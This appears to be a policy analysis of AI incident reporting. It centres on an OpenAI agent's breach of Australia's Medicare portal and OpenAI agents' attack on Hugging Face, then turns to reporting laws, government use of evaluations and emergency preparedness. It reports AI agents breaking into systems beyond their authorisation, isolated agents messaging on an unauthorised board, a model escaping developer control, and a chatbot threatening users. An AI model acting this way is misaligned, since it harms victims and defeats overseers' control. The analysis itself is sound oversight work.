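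The documents show that the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI on 16 September and that Services Australia spoke to the company several times on 19 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) instead dates Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI to 22 September, which would make the agency look even slower.

Some of the delay was reasonable, because an agency has to check an unexpected email before it shuts down a public service. But OpenAI's email went unread for more than 30 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

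Officials also helped keep the breach from the public. On 18 September they worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so there was less need for secrecy to protect it during repairs.

### Who noticed first

In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim raised the alarm. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI reached that conclusion nine days after the attack began, compared with 55 days for the Medicare breach, which the victim had not noticed.

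Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach happened in April, so at least 91 days passed before the public heard of it. Commission officials have said that OpenAI and Anthropic informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly.

Google's case took about as long to become public. One of its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, and Google disclosed this in September, at least 93 days later. It is unclear when Google discovered the intrusions or whether it told any public authority before September. Anthropic's earliest breach happened before them, in April, although the article calls Google's case the first known of its kind.

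No public account of these four cases describes a government detecting an intrusion by itself. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia might not have received that warning without the Hugging Face attack, which prompted OpenAI to search its records. Testing institutes were poorly placed to help because they examine models in their own controlled environments and don't monitor developers' training runs.

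Finding such incidents takes resources that only the developer has. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australian officials cannot repeat either search, so they cannot confirm that the companies found everything.

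### What the law required

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but probably none of them required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Each deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, or of its model's part in it, however long ago the incident happened.

**European Union.** Signatories of the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face attack is the most likely to qualify. If it did, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, a week before the Commission could fine anyone for missing the deadline. The breaches of companies by Anthropic's and Google's models might also qualify if they were serious enough. The Medicare breach is less likely to, because it happened outside the EU and Australian officials rated its impact as low.

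The reporting duty also depends on whether the Act covered the models. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. If OpenAI had built it from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in Europe, the Commission would treat the two as one model and the duty could apply. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the agent because it was still in development.

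California's SB 53 was in force during all four cases. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

But California's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No public account of the four cases mentions a death or injury, which leaves deception. That might fit the Hugging Face attack, because METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages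 on an unauthorised board. There is much less reason to think it fits the other three.

**New York.** The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, but it was not yet in force for any of these cases. New York amended the law to bring it closer to California's, so it may exclude the same kinds of incident.

Suppose that each law had covered the Medicare breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August:

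| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 58 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 17 August | 60 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 70 |
| What OpenAI did | No deadline | 10 September | 84 |

Even the strictest deadline would have removed only 26 of the 84 days, because OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55. Closer monitoring of training could save more time than a shorter deadline. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had let it alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

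A report under any of these laws would also have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York. None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, or that organisation's government. Australia would have depended on a foreign regulator to pass the news on.

### Should notice be compulsory?

OpenAI gave two reasons for its 29-day delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also said that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and so wrote to their technical counterparts instead of ministers.

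A company reviewing billions of runs has some reason to be cautious, because reporting every suspicious record immediately could overwhelm agencies with false alarms. Services Australia needed four days to confirm one correct report. But OpenAI's first notice was only a five-paragraph email, which suggests that it could have sent a useful warning much earlier. While the company investigated, anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could still have exploited it.

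The technical explanation is also only partly convincing. OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used a flaw to enter a government system, but it wrote to an address meant for researchers who find website flaws and want to tell the site's security staff. Kwon accepted that the company should have contacted ministers, and said OpenAI now gives notice immediately, even with partial information.

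OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. On 18 September, an Australian official quoted news reports that gave these deadlines as six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the email to Services Australia. OpenAI can change these deadlines at any time, and it alone decides when an incident is ready to disclose.

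This discretion is the best argument for a legal duty to notify. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a law and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Kwon thought that a law would set "clear expectations". Companies may also prefer one rule for everybody because a voluntary standard makes the most open company look the least safe.

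It is harder to punish companies without discouraging them from looking for incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. That would make executives take safety more seriously. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects prosecution for what it finds may search less thoroughly. A workable law would probably have to punish concealment and poor monitoring much more heavily than incidents that companies find and report promptly.

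### Inquiries and new arrangements

Before the breach, Australia planned to handle major AI incidents through its general crisis management framework, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Keep Australians safe*. Albanese's government set up a taskforce as soon as it announced the breach, and the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. The taskforce would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

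On 10 November, 61 days after OpenAI's email, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Albanese said these included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" it. The review also proposed protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, and recommended that officials study a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying it "rapidly", and the AI Safety Institute would assess models.

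The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with a breach that went undetected for 84 days. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. They therefore did not determine whether OpenAI broke the law, although some press reports concluded that it had not.

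None of these plans had the force of law by early December. In late November, Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* still listed the regulator and the mandatory protections as plans for 2027. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to set out how companies notify the government, but the length of the reporting period was still unclear in November. In the meantime, Australia depends on OpenAI's promise of immediate notice and on a task force the company has announced to propose better ways to notify governments (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*).

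In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force began telling companies to report incidents, but Congress had not passed a law requiring them to.

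After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the United States and China would also set up a channel for sharing news of AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It is unclear whether either side had used it by early December. Each government can warn the other only about incidents it has heard of, so the channel will work poorly if developers take weeks to tell their own governments.

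## Whether legislators and ministers used the published reports

A government can receive a report without acting on it. To show that a legislator or minister used one, outsiders need some trace of that use, such as a citation in a law or official paper, testimony at a hearing, a minister's public statement, or a decision whose record names the report. A minister's praise at a report's launch is weak evidence, because the minister may not use the report afterwards. A legislator who quotes a test result in a formal letter has at least found it useful. The record of a decision is the best evidence, although officials sometimes choose their evidence after they have made up their minds.

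Politicians learn much of what they know about AI in private, so the lack of a public record that they used a report is weak evidence that they didn't. In May 2026, Anthropic gave members of the House Committee on Homeland Security one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos in Congress. In July, the Homeland Security members joined members of the House's China committee in a war game about AI-enabled attacks. They had also watched a closed-door demonstration of AI models without safeguards. The public knows about these sessions largely because the Homeland Security committee listed them as background in a press release on another subject, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

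Governments also withhold documents that might show whether officials used the reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to produce key papers on its voluntary testing framework. The White House had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the papers under freedom-of-information law. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the papers rely on CAISI's tests.

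### AISI's Trends Report

The British government offered the Trends Report to "decision makers in the UK and across the world" but made no policy recommendations in it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as saying at the launch in December 2025 that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of how the government thought about AI. This is weak evidence that ministers used the report, because Narayan was promoting his own department's work and named no decision that depended on it.

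There is clearer evidence that ministers used AISI's faster publications. When ministers wrote to business leaders in April 2026, their press release cited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. In November, Burnham cited a letter on automated AI research the day after AISI's directors wrote it. Each document dealt with a single urgent subject, so a minister could easily connect it with something to say or do. A survey of two years of testing is much harder to connect with a particular decision, even if officials read it carefully.

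Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Trends Report makes no recommendations, so it can't have been the source of this one, though its measurements could support the case for a bill. AISI's director also wrote directly to a parliamentary committee to say that the institute had been unable to test Mythos 5.1. That letter was probably more useful to MPs overseeing the institute than a year-old chart.

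Some of AISI's influence would leave no citation. When the Trends Report came out, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. If she told him about a result, he didn't need to read the report, and nobody had to record where the advice came from.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report was written for governments, and it is well documented that they received it. Bengio's team had an edition ready for each of the summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, so ministers had the findings in time for their meetings. This does not show that the findings changed any government's position.

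Ministers had little time to study the first full edition, which the UK published on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit opened. The government added translated summaries to its web page on 18 February, after the summit, although delegates may have received them earlier.

The United States refused to back the second edition, but US officials had commented on drafts, so at least some of them must have read it. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the US government failed to take the report seriously.

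Academic work on AI policy cites the report. For instance, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists the first full edition among its references. Such citations show that the report has become a common reference for people who advise governments, but not that legislators have used it in drafting laws. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, which makes such use harder to trace. A legislator could base a clause on their account of weak safeguards without the wording showing it.

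### CAISI's evaluations in Congress

Of the three outputs, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek has the clearest record of use. When NIST announced it in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". On 29 April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the House's homeland security and China committees, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In a letter to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, they wrote that "federal testing" had found Chinese models repeating Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

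The published extract does not name the tester, but the claim closely matches the fourfold difference that CAISI found, which Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* also reported. If CAISI was the source, the letter came 211 days after it published the finding. The chairmen had other reasons to investigate, including a White House memo that accused Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale. The test result strengthened their case, but they would probably have opened the investigation without it.

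In a joint report published on 20 November, the chairmen warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The report has a classified annex, so the public version can't show all the evidence used.

Congress paid more attention to CAISI's publications after officials told the centre to stop issuing them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked about them in June 2026, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he cited two CAISI evaluations, the one from September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026. He argued that they helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

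On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked Lutnick to explain why CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments. He also complained that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, which Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study. The Republican chairmen had used such results in April, so legislators in both parties had found a use for them before CAISI stopped providing them.

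Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and AISI had published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Khanna cited this finding when he asked how the department would deal with future Chinese models, so a CAISI finding could still reach a legislator within weeks. But the assessment again covered a foreign model, and Congress had no comparable new findings about American models.

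Legislators also asked for other information. On 3 August five Democratic senators requested an unclassified account, with a classified annex if necessary, of how the administration decided who could use advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they also wanted a framework in law, partly because unpredictable restrictions might drive customers to Chinese models. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that Democrats were still pressing the White House for the testing framework on 6 October.

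CAISI's work also has support in Congress that does not depend on any particular finding. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill to make the centre permanent, called its evaluations "essential" for the agencies that regulate individual industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. At a hearing in July 2026, he said the centre would need closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million in his bill. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he illustrated the urgency with OpenAI's disclosure that week that it had lost control of a model, which then attacked Hugging Face. He may have chosen this example because an attack on a known company is easier to explain to colleagues than a benchmark score.

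### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Even a minister who reads every report has to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma".

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause harm H, and that a policy costing C would prevent it. The government can adopt the policy now, or wait for a test and adopt it only if the test confirms the danger. If the danger is real, there is a probability q that the harm happens during the wait. Acting now costs C, while waiting costs p(qH + C) on average. Acting now is therefore better when

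q > C(1 − p) / (pH)

If p is 20%, H is 10 and C is 1, the government should act now only if q is above 40%. If the policy costs a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 4%, so cheap measures need much less evidence than expensive ones. People disagree about all of these numbers, though, and tests can be wrong.

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They wanted researchers to establish the marginal risk of AI, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Doing so guards against expensive rules based on hype, which could burden companies without making anyone safer. A larger group developed the argument in *Science*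 in 2025, and held that policy should also speed up the production of evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied to the 2024 version. It agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that demanding too much of it before acting can keep governments from ever getting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record so far is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

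Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have a history of using calls for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta. Readers should have known about those ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. Its resemblance to the tobacco lobby's language doesn't either, since people with good motives also ask for evidence.

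Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more persuasive. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their models, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues consider a lack of evidence a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce evidence. Process rules also usually have a low C in the calculation above, and without them the government may wait for a test that is never carried out.

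Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and related measures that would produce evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the UK had each adopted only one, by creating an AI institute. Critics say such rules would burden developers and might lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised many of these steps, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy has worked. They probably give too little weight to the cost to governments, which need skilled staff to read the filings.

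The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues criticise it for giving regulators no specific role in them. The 2025 group included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped propose a national registry two years earlier.

California's experience also suggests that duties to publish and report can be common ground. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A report written for him, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025. Later that year the state enacted SB 53, which consists largely of process rules. Newsom accepted its duties to publish and report after rejecting the earlier bill, but this sequence does not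 prove that the report caused the law.

### Was the US government ready for an AI emergency?

Good evidence helps only if a government can act on it quickly. In July 2024 Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies:

- An AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and the company keeps using it for fear of rivals until the system escapes control. Some employees are worried but do not know which officials to tell.
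- A developer pauses work on a powerful model to build better safeguards, and a foreign state steals the model's weights with an insider's help.
- A company releases a model's weights to the public, and users get round its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

For each scenario, Wasil and colleagues asked who would notice the danger and what officials could do next. They found several possible sources of warning, including company reports, tests, whistleblowers and intelligence work, but each had gaps. Biden's executive order required companies to share safety test results but not to run the tests, and companies could choose whether to give testers access to their models. The government's National Preparedness Report also omitted AI risks.

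If AI research began to accelerate out of control, Wasil and colleagues thought officials should halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours. They focused on preventing the theft of weights because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. They based their recommendations on written scenarios, which they claimed only were plausible, and did not test real agencies in an exercise. Their work is therefore more useful for identifying missing arrangements than for judging how well existing ones would perform.

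They made ten recommendations. By early December 2026 the government had made some progress on several of them but had not clearly completed any of those listed below.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Companies promote outside evaluators but can limit their access |
| A unit for AI emergencies | The Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how the government learns of incidents |
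| Plans with set triggers for action | A testing framework exists, but its terms are secret |
| Regular emergency drills | Members of Congress held a war game in July |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Still unsettled |
| Fast communication with other countries | The US has announced an incident channel with China |

The war game may have taught legislators a good deal, but the executive agencies are the ones that need to practise, because they would have to respond in a real emergency. In January 2025, Trump ended the federal requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. State laws now require some reports, but these go to officials in California or New York, not to the national security agencies that would handle an emergency.

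The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 partly tested the first scenario, because a developer temporarily lost control of its agents. The victim raised the alarm, and none of the federal government's channels is known to have done so.

Responsibility for AI risks is still divided among many officials. In August, the five senators who asked about access to advanced models addressed their letter to six people (Senator Schiff's office, 2026): the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By the end of November, the chief of staff and the cyber director had both been replaced.
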